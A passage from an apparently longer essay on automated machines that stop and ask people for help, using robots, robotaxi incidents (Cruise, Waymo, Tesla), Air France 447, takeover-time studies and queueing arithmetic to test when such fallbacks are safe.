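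A spacecraft has to wait much longer for help, because a radio signal from Earth can take over 20 minutes to reach Mars. When it detects a serious fault, it enters *safe mode*, in which it turns its solar panels towards the Sun, switches off non-essential equipment and listens for commands. Nothing is likely to run into it, so it can stay like this for days. But stopping is unsafe during the engine burn that puts it into orbit round a planet. If the engine stops during the burn, the craft flies past the planet, so engineers generally program it to carry on through faults until the burn is over.

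A stopped car is a hazard on a motorway. The analysis in the Cruise filing puts drivers' response time to an unexpected hazard at night at about 2 to 3 seconds. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 150 m to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until it is 100 m away, that driver hits it at over 24 m/s (88 km/h). At a city speed of 10 m/s, the same driver stops in 33 m. An automated car may therefore be right to stop in its lane on a city street, but on a motorway it should usually keep going until it reaches a hard shoulder or an exit.

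An airliner cannot pause in flight. It can circle while its fuel lasts, but its safe state is on the ground, perhaps an hour away, and until then it has to keep flying with whatever still works. When the autopilot gives control to the crew, as it did on Air France 447, they have to start flying the plane by hand immediately.

So premise 3 is easy to meet for the arm, and for the spacecraft outside a few critical hours. Whether the car meets it depends on the road, and the aircraft doesn't meet it. A designer who wants an aircraft to ask for help has to make sure it can fly safely without the answer.

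### Robots that freeze in crowds

A robot among people may stop because its software classifies every path as unsafe. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this *freezing robot problem* in 2010.

Suppose the hospital corridor is 3 m wide, the delivery robot is 0.6 m wide, and a visitor 0.5 m wide is walking towards it close to one wall. The robot has to keep 1 m away from the visitor, so it needs 0.5 + 1 + 0.6 = 2.1 m, which leaves 0.9 m to spare. The visitor will keep to the wall, but the robot's software can't predict that. If it allows for another 0.3 m of sideways movement with every second it looks ahead, the spare 0.9 m is used up after three seconds. If the two will meet in five seconds, the software finds no safe way past and the robot stands still, even though the visitor would have left it enough room. With several people, these growing margins merge and block the whole corridor.

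*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports the argument, from Trautman's line of work, that a robot could still get stuck even if it predicted each person's path perfectly. If two visitors approach side by side, one along each wall, a robot that knows their exact paths is still stuck, because the gap between them is 2 m and the robot needs 2.6 m. If the two visitors met a hospital porter in that corridor instead, one of them would drop behind the other without thinking.

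Trautman and Krause propose including this cooperation in the model. The software predicts the robot's path and people's paths together, assuming that everyone is trying to avoid a collision, instead of first predicting where people will go and then looking for a gap. It can then find the plan in which the robot keeps to one side and the nearer visitor falls in behind the other, so 2.1 m is enough.

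This makes the robot more useful, but it also means the robot depends on people moving as the model predicts. A patient who is looking at a phone, or who cannot see well, may not make room. The one-metre limit therefore has to stay in force, so that the robot can set off when the model predicts that someone will move over, but stops if they don't.

Other work tries to keep the robot out of such spots. *Frozone* (2020) uses people's speeds and directions to predict where the robot is likely to get boxed in, and steers it away. The robot froze less often than with the comparison methods, though according to the paper, no robot can avoid freezing altogether without human cooperation. In *L2B* (2020), the robot can address the people around it to clear a path. This is a kind of help request, made to the people who can answer it fastest. A visitor could free the robot by taking one step, while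 a porter at the other end of the building might need several minutes.

### The Cruise collision

The worst outcome of a fallback in this literature happened when a car that had already stopped started moving again. On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked too late, hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her with its front wheel and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

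These details come from investigations that Cruise paid for. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the causes of the crash. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and the public version of Exponent's report has large gaps where Cruise removed confidential material. However, the findings on the second movement are unflattering to the company.

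Cruise's software responded differently to different kinds of collision. After some, the car made an emergency stop and stayed there. After others, it made an "outermost lane stop", moving to the edge of the road, out of the traffic. Just before the impact, the software stopped tracking the woman accurately. It therefore got her location wrong, classified the collision as a side impact, and directed the car to pull over.

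The car was already in the outermost lane, so even this mistake need not have made it move. But its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software rejected the spot where the car stood and moved the car to find another. A side camera had the woman's legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected them but never classified them as part of a person.

A much cruder signal ended the dragging. Her body was holding back the car, and one rear wheel began to turn differently from the others. The mismatch put the car into a degraded state, which made it stop. Koopman reports that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

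Exponent found no broken hardware or software. Koopman classes the crash under *functional insufficiencies*, cases where a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. The pull-over was meant to make the car safer after something had gone wrong, but it relied on the same tracking and map as ordinary driving, and both were wrong. The safety filters described earlier also depend on correct sensing.

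A fallback should therefore need as little perception as possible, or use different sensors from the system it replaces. Staying put after a collision needs almost no perception, while pulling over requires the car to correctly detect everything around and under it. The wheel sensors helped because they didn't depend on the software recognising a person.

Staying put would also have given a human time to look. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a brief wait for them would have been justified, despite public pressure to keep streets clear. He can imagine that this pressure shaped the design, since Cruise had been heavily criticised for cars that stopped and blocked traffic. Waiting can be dangerous on some roads, as the motorway example shows, but on a city street with a 25 mph limit it seems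 clearly safer than pulling over.

### Stopped cars in the way

Cruise's critics had reason to complain about blocked streets. San Francisco's fire department had counted about 50 written reports of interference by driverless cars so far in 2023, according to *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, a set of slides from the City & County of San Francisco dated August of that year. Some reports described cars driving into areas where fire crews were working, and others described cars stopping in front of fire stations or on the way to an emergency.

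More recent cases mostly involve Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six cases in which first responders had to deal with a stuck car. In August 2025, a fire closed a motorway at Redwood City, California, and the highway patrol turned the traffic round, but a Waymo car could not turn round. A Waymo employee rang the emergency number to ask officers to drive the car away and find transport for its passenger. According to Blasting News (2026), an Italian outlet that relayed TechCrunch's investigation, an officer drove the car to a car park about 30 minutes after the call.

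On 1 March 2026, a Waymo robotaxi stopped across a street in Austin, Texas, in front of an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. The ambulance took another route. Emergency services credited a police officer with moving the car, but AI Incident Database's *Waymo Robotaxi Reportedly Obstructed Ambulance Responding to Austin Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the officer spoke to Waymo through the car's speaker before the car drove into a garage. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) reports that, according to the ambulance service, the car briefly delayed one ambulance without significantly affecting patients.

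After a fatal gas explosion in Dallas, a Waymo blocked emergency crews for over three minutes. A remote worker spent part of that time asking for an officer's identification. This account comes from the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, so some details may be wrong.

San Francisco held a hearing the day after the Austin shooting because a power cut in December 2025 had left Waymos standing at dark traffic lights. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency management department, testified that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars. She said one of her staff had waited on hold to Waymo for nearly an hour. According to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*, the company replied that responders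 had asked for a way to move its cars, that it did not want this to become the default, and that it preferred the cars to leave the lane on their own where they could. It had trained 1,000 responders in the city. One of the city's supervisors answered that the training amounted to better preparing responders to do Waymo's job.

By July 2026 the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, was also criticising driverless cars. Its call to action, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, describes a "clear pattern" of the cars interfering with first responders. The agency complains that cars have blocked ambulances and driven straight into emergency scenes, past flares and traffic cones. In its letter, it calls this a "functional insufficiency" (Carrier Management, 2026), the term Koopman applied to Cruise. A car that stopped less readily would block fewer ambulances but drive into more emergency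 scenes. To reduce both problems, a car has to recognise an emergency scene early enough to stay out of it.

Outsiders can also make such machines stop on purpose, so keeping them available is a question of security as well as of engineering.

*Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026), however, cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, that found Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. Where human drivers would have had 100 such crashes, Waymo's cars had 32. Avoiding 68 of every 100 crashes matters far more than six stuck cars and a delayed ambulance, even if TechCrunch found only a fraction of the cases. The cars probably avoided some of those crashes because they stop when in doubt.

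Crash statistics leave out blocked roads, as Tsipursky notes, and nobody outside Waymo can add them, since the company declined to tell TechCrunch how often its cars need rescuing. The stops also cluster at fires, power cuts and crowded holidays, when streets are least like those the cars usually drive on and a blocked lane can do the most harm. On 4 July 2026, Waymos stalled among the crowds in San Francisco on a night when fire crews there took more than 500 calls (The Next Web, 2026). On the evidence so far, stopping in uncertain situations has probably made these cars safer overall, but it has also shifted part of the burden onto people who never agreed to bear it.

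### Comparing two times

A designer can test premise 3 by comparing how long the machine can safely stay stopped with how long help takes. Help time runs from when the machine stops until somebody has resolved the problem. It includes noticing the request, connecting, any time on hold, understanding the scene and acting.

The search drone from the section on fixed limits is hovering 3 km from home in still air with 12 minutes of battery left. It needs 5 minutes to fly back, so it can wait 7 minutes for its operator. If the operator takes one minute to answer, the pause is safe. For a car in a motorway lane, the pause may stay safe for only a few seconds, and the Redwood City car waited half an hour. No improvement in the call centre will reduce a wait that long to a few seconds, so the car has to leave the lane before it asks for help.

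The average wait can be misleading because the longest waits cause the harm. Suppose the delivery robot is carrying a drug that will spoil if a stop lasts more than ten minutes, and the porter takes two minutes on average to sort out a problem. If the waits follow an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, the chance of exceeding ten minutes is *e*⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. With ten requests a day, the robot spoils a delivery about once a fortnight. If the porter's average rises to four minutes, the chance becomes *e*⁻²·⁵, or about 8%, and the robot spoils about four deliveries every five days, twelve times as many as before.

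A safe pause can also become unsafe without warning. A robot may stand harmlessly in a corridor all afternoon, then suddenly be in the way of a running resuscitation team. A remote operator won't be fast enough to move it, so someone nearby has to be able to push it aside, much as responders asked to be able to move Waymo's cars.

If a machine fails the test, its designers can have it ask earlier, while it still has somewhere safe to wait. They can let it continue slowly to a safer place, if it can still perceive the way there. Or they can keep it out of places where it cannot wait safely. A car that may need help in a long tunnel without a hard shoulder should ask before entering, or take another road.

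## What a person can do when asked

Once the machine has stopped somewhere safe and its request has reached someone, that person must decide better than the machine would have alone for premise 4 to hold. How likely this is depends on whether the machine asks the person to supply a fact, choose among options, approve a plan, or take over the controls.

The delivery robot that finds a bed across the corridor could make any of these requests:

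| Request | What the robot asks | What the porter needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Supply a fact | Is this a bed or a builder's barrier? | What one picture shows |
| Choose among options | East corridor or service lift? | How busy each route is and how urgent the delivery is |
| Approve a plan | May I cross the ambulance yard, enter by the loading bay and arrive 15 minutes late? | Whether every step will work, and what the plan has left out, such as whether the drug can stand the heat outside |
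| Take over the controls | Will you drive me round the bed? | The gap on each side, the robot's speed and how it responds to the controls, from moment to moment |

Each request in the table includes most of the work of the ones above it. Choosing well between two routes takes facts about both, and a plan is a series of choices. A person driving the robot has to form a plan and carry it out while the scene changes. So for the same blocked corridor, a good answer takes more knowledge and time the further down the table the request is. This order may not hold across different situations, since a pharmacist may need longer to identify a loose pill than a porter needs to back a robot up by a metre.

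The time it takes to *give* an answer doesn't rise in the same way. The porter might need five minutes to check the plan to cross the ambulance yard, but can approve it with one tap.

### Accepting the machine's suggestion

People who receive automated advice tend to rely on it instead of checking for themselves, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. They may overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or follow its advice despite contrary evidence in front of them.

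Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured the second kind of error in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had supplied the suggestions themselves and made some wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 45%.

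This matters for a machine that asks for help only when it is in doubt, because its first choice will often be wrong in those cases. Suppose the delivery robot's preferred route is right half the time when it asks. A porter who followed suggestions as readily as the least experienced radiologists would choose correctly in 80% of the cases where the robot was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. That is 50% overall, no better than the robot alone. A porter who resembled the most experienced radiologists would be right about 64% of the time. These figures are not estimates for porters, since grading X-rays is not much like choosing a corridor, but premise 4 can fail in this way even when someone answers every call.

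A simple precaution is for the robot to show the porter the picture and the options, but withhold its own preference until the porter has answered. This works when the robot asks for a fact or a choice, but not when it asks the porter to approve a plan, because the plan already shows what the robot prefers. In that case, the robot could ask about the riskiest steps separately, such as whether the loading bay is open, before asking the porter to approve the whole plan.

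### Bainbridge's argument

The classic case against relying on a person in an emergency is a five-page paper about chemical plants and flight decks. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, was writing about operators who watch an automatic system and take over when it fails. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people the ones they couldn't work out how to automate.
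2. People usually have to take over when something has gone wrong. They then need more skill than usual, and a lighter workload.
3. Skill and knowledge fade without use. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new level of output smoothly, in very few actions. After months of only watching, the same operator may overshoot and correct repeatedly, and struggle to tell whether the trouble comes from the plant or from the corrections.
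4. A good decision also needs an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing, and that takes time to build. Operators who controlled plants by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get it.
5. Automation takes away both the practice and the running picture.

People are therefore least prepared for the cases that the machine leaves to them. The problem gets worse as the machine improves, because operators get less practice when it rarely fails. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She adds that the operators of her day still had skills from running systems manually, which later generations would lack.

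The paper relies entirely on other people's experiments, but its third and fourth steps are hard to doubt. The first two are weaker when applied to a machine that asks for advice, because a task that is hard to automate need not be hard for a person. For example, the person who asked for a bowl in the microwave needs no training to say which bowl they meant. The argument therefore applies much more strongly when a person has to take over the controls than when they only have to supply a fact.

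A person on call also avoids the strain of constant watching. Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it.

Operators also get more practice when they serve many machines. If a robot calls for help once in 1,000 hours, an operator who looks after only that robot for 1,600 hours a year will answer fewer than two calls a year. But 500 such robots working at the same time produce a call about every two hours, so each member of a five-person team would answer one about every ten hours. Even a busy team will mostly practise on common problems and may never have dealt with the one that does serious harm.

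Bainbridge's remedies depend on how easily the process can be shut down and how quickly someone or something must respond. If shutting the process down is simple and cheap, it should shut down automatically. If it can safely be left for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and respond. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. When the time available is between seconds and several minutes, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they can carry them out without having to think, which takes frequent sessions on a realistic simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommends that operators also learn general strategies for solving problems.

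### How quickly drivers take back the wheel

Researchers have studied handovers most closely in cars. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In each study, a car drove itself until a warning or a hazard required the driver to act, and the researchers timed how long the driver took to brake, steer or press a button. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

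Much of the spread reflects how long the drivers were given to take over. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which nobody needed to hurry. In direct comparisons within a study, a longer time limit added 1.35 seconds on average. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds, and drivers who had already been through one takeover were one second faster the next time. That last result supports Bainbridge's point about practice. It also means that many of the averages understate how long a first takeover takes, since most of the studies tested the same people more than once.

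Zhang and colleagues caution against using their averages to decide how much warning is safe. Crashes come from the slowest drivers, and the averages leave out people who never reacted. Only five of the studies used a real car. The averages also measure when drivers first did something, not whether it was the right thing, and in some experiments drivers swerved and braked quickly but dangerously when time was short. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang et al. (2025) credit this meta-analysis with showing that longer time limits also improve how well people take over, but it measured only time. The evidence on quality that it mentions comes from an earlier review of eleven studies, which judged anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver.

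After touching the controls, a driver also needs time to start driving well. *Transition to Manual* (2014), a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues, found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off before their steering settled. At 110 km/h, a car travels 83 m in 2.72 seconds and more than a kilometre in 40 seconds.

### Ten seconds' warning

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's attention. The original version allowed them only up to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. When such a system reaches a limit, it has to issue a "transition demand", which asks the driver to take over. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime and switches off any film or game on its screens. It has to make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. If the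 driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which slows it to a standstill. It has to wait at least 10 seconds after the demand began before starting this manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe failure, in which case it may start at once.

For an event the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, it has to ask the driver to take over early enough that it can stop before the exit if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 m in 10 seconds and needs another 163 m to stop at 4 m/s², the most it should normally use for this manoeuvre, so it has to ask at least 524 m ahead. For an unexpected event, it only has to ask as soon as it detects the problem. If it first detects roadworks 250 m away, it will reach them in 7 seconds unless it slows down, so the rules require the system to keep handling whatever happens, including by emergency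 braking, until the driver takes over.

Ten seconds is well above the 2.72-second average and is adequate according to another review that Zhang and colleagues cite, but it is far below the 35 to 40 seconds that drivers needed to steady their steering. The comparison is not quite direct, because the regulation's ten seconds is how long the car waits for a driver who doesn't respond. A driver who responds after three seconds gets control then. The regulation also requires at least two signs within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. But someone can blink and sit upright without knowing that a lorry is alongside. The rules make it likely that an awake person will be holding the wheel, but that person must still work out what is happening.

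Mercedes-Benz won approval for its Drive Pilot system under this regulation in December 2021. In January 2026 it left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class, its flagship car, reportedly because few customers wanted it and it cost a lot to make. The decision is better evidence about the market than about safety, but it means one of the best-known attempts at this kind of handover has stalled.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved rules for cars that need no driver in reserve, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Makers must present a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists the new rule as number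 185. Amendments to Regulation 157 were on the agenda of the same session, according to the Council of the EU. A car without a driver has nobody on board to warn, so it has to reach a safe stop by itself, and any person it then asks for help is somewhere else.

### Air France 447

The Air France 447 crash began with a handover that gave the crew no chance to stop and think. On 1 June 2009, the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The airspeed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigators, describes what the crew had to work with.

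The system that controls engine thrust disconnected too, and the flight computers changed to a mode without automatic protection against a stall, a loss of lift that happens when the nose is too high relative to the airflow. The captain was resting outside the cockpit. The two co-pilots heard the autopilot alarm and received a list of lost functions, but no message identified unreliable airspeed as the cause, so they had to work that out themselves.

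The crew needed only to keep the nose and the engines at their usual settings, and the aircraft would have flown on. The speed readings recovered within about a minute. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed nearly 3,000 feet and lost speed. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The captain came back about 50 seconds later, when the aircraft was already falling steeply. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

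Forty-six seconds is more than four times the warning in Regulation 157, and longer than the drivers in Merat's experiment took to settle their steering. More time alone might not have saved the crew, because they didn't know what was wrong. Later, the stall warning also became misleading. It stopped when the aircraft's measured speed became so low that the computers rejected the readings. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

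The investigators also found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand or deal with unreliable airspeed at high altitude. This is close to Bainbridge's third step. The autopilot flew nearly all of the cruise, so the pilots had little practice at the one thing they suddenly had to do. The accident shows how much information a crew lacks when a machine hands over the controls without a diagnosis. An autopilot that held the nose and thrust steady for a minute and displayed the fault would have left the crew with a much easier problem. The accident doesn't show that pilots usually do worse than automation would, because other crews had met the same fault and recovered.

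### Advising a car and driving it

A person can help a stuck car from a distance through *remote assistance*, in which the car still drives itself, or *teleoperation*, in which the person drives it. Waymo uses remote assistance. The company told a US senator in a February 2026 letter that its staff do not drive the cars, but give guidance that a car's software can accept or reject (quoted in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, 2026).

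After a Waymo car hit a schoolchild in Santa Monica, California, it stopped in its lane almost at once. A remote assistant rang the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. The child reported minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). In 2023, by contrast, the Cruise robotaxi pulled over before anyone had checked the scene.

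On the morning of 12 January 2026, a remote assistant gave a wrong answer to a Waymo car in Austin, Texas. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a bus that had stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo car, which was empty and coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, though nobody was hurt.

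This was the simplest of the four requests, because the car was already stationary and the assistant could have answered by reading a single fact from a picture. The car had correctly stopped for the bus, then passed it because of the assistant's answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, so it is too early to blame automation bias, a poor image or haste. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant replied, which may or may not have influenced the answer. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars to update their software because of similar incidents. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another incident on 25 March.

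One wrong answer doesn't show how often assistants make mistakes, but a car could reduce the harm from such mistakes by treating the answer as evidence instead of an order. Suppose the car's sensors put the chance that the signals are active at 90%, and assistants answer this question correctly 95% of the time. Among 1,000 such cases, the signals are active in 900, and the assistant wrongly answers "no" in 45 of them. In the other 100, the assistant correctly answers "no" 95 times. After a "no", the chance that the signals are active and children may be boarding is therefore still 45 in 140, or about one in three. A car that made this calculation would stay stopped and ask a second person. Waymo's letter suggests that its cars can reject advice, but this car followed it.

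Tesla's remote staff sometimes drive the cars themselves. In July 2025 in Austin, one of the company's robotaxis would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for support. According to Electrek's account of Tesla's crash reports, a teleoperator took control, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. In January 2026 a monitor in another car asked for help with navigation, and a teleoperator drove it into a construction barricade at 9 miles an hour. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that both cars had the monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. A third crash happened in Houston in May 2026, when an operator trying to get a car out of a dead end drove it onto a grassy slope and into a hidden tree stump at 2 miles an hour.

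Tesla doesn't publish how many remote interventions went well, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often they end in a collision. Electrek remarks that every intervention in a crash report did, but crash reports only cover interventions that ended that way. The crashes were slow and minor. Still, in each case the car couldn't proceed, and the person's driving caused the collision.

Driving over a mobile connection is harder than driving from the driver's seat. The operator sees only what the cameras show, cannot feel the car move and receives the picture late. If the picture and the operator's commands take a total of 0.3 seconds to travel, a car moves more than a metre during that delay at 8 miles an hour and about 27 cm at 2 miles an hour. Waymo has built a tool that lets a specially trained employee move a stuck car at 2 miles an hour with the steering at fixed angles, though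 the company says it has never used the tool outside training. These limits make sense, but the tree stump shows that slow driving only reduces the damage from an obstacle nobody has seen.

### What a pause leaves unsolved

Defenders of stopping and asking can accept nearly all of the evidence on takeovers and reply that it concerns a different design. The drivers who needed 40 seconds to steady a car, and the pilots who had 46 seconds before a stall, had to take control of moving vehicles. If the machine stops first and asks only for advice, nobody has to take control, and a human assistant can take two minutes to study the scene if necessary. Bainbridge concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have no time pressure, but are less effective under it.

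This reply seems right for machines that can stop safely, and it gives designers a good reason to prefer the requests at the top of the table to a handover. But when a car stops on a road and traffic queues behind it, the assistant may still feel pressure to hurry.

An answer can also be out of date by the time it arrives. A porter might look at a picture of an empty corridor and take 20 seconds to tell the robot to go left. A visitor can walk 24 m in that time and may now be in the way. The robot should therefore treat "go left" as a choice of route, keep applying its one-metre rule, and ask again if the scene has changed or the answer is more than, say, half a minute old. This protection is harder to apply in a handover, because the porter may have taken the controls specifically to get the robot past a limit.

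A pause also doesn't give the person information that the machine never sent. The assistant in Michigan had only a question and whatever the cameras supplied. If a picture is too dark or cuts off the edge of a bus, looking at it for longer won't help. The machine could send several views and a few seconds of video from before it stopped, and the assistant should be able to ask for more. The person's prior knowledge also matters, as the differences between novice and expert supervisors suggest. A porter who knows that the kitchen uses the service lift at noon will choose a better route than a stranger with the same picture.

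The wording of the question can also do harm. If the machine asks "Is this a school bus with active signals?", "no" could mean that it is not a school bus or that its signals are off. Separate questions would show which one the assistant meant. Each question should also allow the answer "I can't tell", and the machine should stay where it is if the assistant gives that answer.

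## How many requests people can answer

An answer helps only if someone is free to give it in time. Premise 5 is that requests are few enough for people to answer. A first test is to multiply the number of machines by the requests each one makes per hour and the minutes each request takes. The result is the number of minutes of work that arrive each hour, and each person on duty can do at most 60. If a hospital has ten delivery robots that each call three times an hour, and each call takes two minutes, the calls take 60 minutes an hour. A single porter would have no time for anything else, including walking to a robot that needs a push.

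### The sum for a robotaxi fleet

Waymo stated in a letter released by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that in February 2026 it had more than 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide "at any given time", so it must employ more than 70 in total. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that the 70 include the Event Response Team, which handles tasks such as collisions and dealing with the emergency services, so somewhat fewer are free for routine questions. These figures are probably out of date. Waymo counted six US cities in the letter, and by August it was deploying cars to 15, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

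Waymo has not published how often its cars ask for help, and says only that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by a senator's office on seven companies with automated vehicles, found that all seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff help. The handling times and request rates below are therefore assumptions.

If each request takes 30 seconds, one person can answer 120 an hour and 70 people can answer 8,400. For a fleet of 3,000 cars, that is 2.8 requests per car per hour. If every car sent six requests an hour, 9,600 of the 18,000 would go unanswered. If each request took 10 seconds, the same 70 people could answer 25,200 an hour, which is enough to handle all 18,000.

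The backlog would eventually level off, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't send another request. At six requests per hour of driving and 30 seconds per answer, this would happen when 1,400 cars were moving and 1,600, more than half the fleet, were stopped, each waiting about 11 minutes for an answer.

Waymo's cars probably make far fewer than 8,400 requests an hour on an ordinary day. They drive over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour, so that rate would mean one request every 2.8 miles. Waymo also claims in its letter that the cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests before an agent answers. If that is right, 70 people are probably enough on a normal day, though the company's statement is the only evidence outsiders have.

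Waits can become long even when staff have some time to spare, because calls arrive irregularly. Suppose calls reach one porter at random and take three minutes on average, some much longer than others. A standard queueing formula gives the average wait as the average handling time multiplied by *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of the porter's time spent on calls. If the porter is busy half the time, a robot waits three minutes on average. At 80% the wait is 12 minutes, and at 95% it is 57.

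A large team does much better. On the same assumptions, with 30-second calls, 70 agents who are busy 95% of the time keep callers waiting only about five seconds, because one of them finishes a call every half second or so. This is a good reason to pool agents, as Waymo does. But a large team also gets little warning of overload, because waits stay at a few seconds until requests come close to capacity and then rise very quickly.

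### When one event makes many machines ask

If 3,000 cars each asked for help once an hour at unrelated times, about 50 requests would arrive in an average minute, and rarely more than 70. A team that can answer 140 a minute would hardly ever fall behind. This calculation doesn't hold when many machines ask for the same reason, much as two sensors that normally fail independently can both fail in thick fog.

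Waymo's remote assistants received more requests than they could answer promptly on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports that the first lights failed at around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed down. Some cars stayed at dark junctions until they got a reply. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

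According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, in which a car stands for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. The car eventually drove on in over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the city's transport planning agency, SFCTA (2026), both report more than 1,500 stalled cars, but they seem to have counted stops as cars. Waymo is partly responsible for the confusion because it kept the figure confidential at first, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported.

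The cars could mostly have managed without help. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's first account, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that Saturday. Even if all 1,593 stops had been at dark lights, that would be fewer than one stop for every four crossings. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks early on "out of an abundance of caution" and that they had worked in smaller outages.

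A rough calculation shows why they did not work in this one. If all 829 cars had requested help at once, and 70 agents had handled only those requests at 30 seconds each, the last car would have waited about six minutes. It might then have requested help again at the next dark traffic light, a few blocks away.

The delays harmed the emergency services. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars got in their way. One ambulance was 40 minutes late, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The overload also reached Waymo's phone line for first responders, whose calls competed with the cars' requests for Waymo's attention. City dispatchers called the line 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and the wait of nearly an hour that the city's emergency chief described was on this line.

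Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", and that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. The distinction is useful, but the cars were also designed to ask for help regardless of how many others were asking. Smith warns that if the power cut had also brought down wireless communications, no remote help could have reached the cars. He wants developers and regulators to plan for emergencies in which remote assistants are overwhelmed.

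### What Waymo changed

According to Waymo's filing, a sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights now sets off an internal alert so that staff can act sooner. This fleet-wide trigger could work like the running totals described in the section on fixed limits. The filing also says that staff can now mark a region as having a power cut. Cars there can then attribute the dark lights to the power cut, so they send fewer requests.

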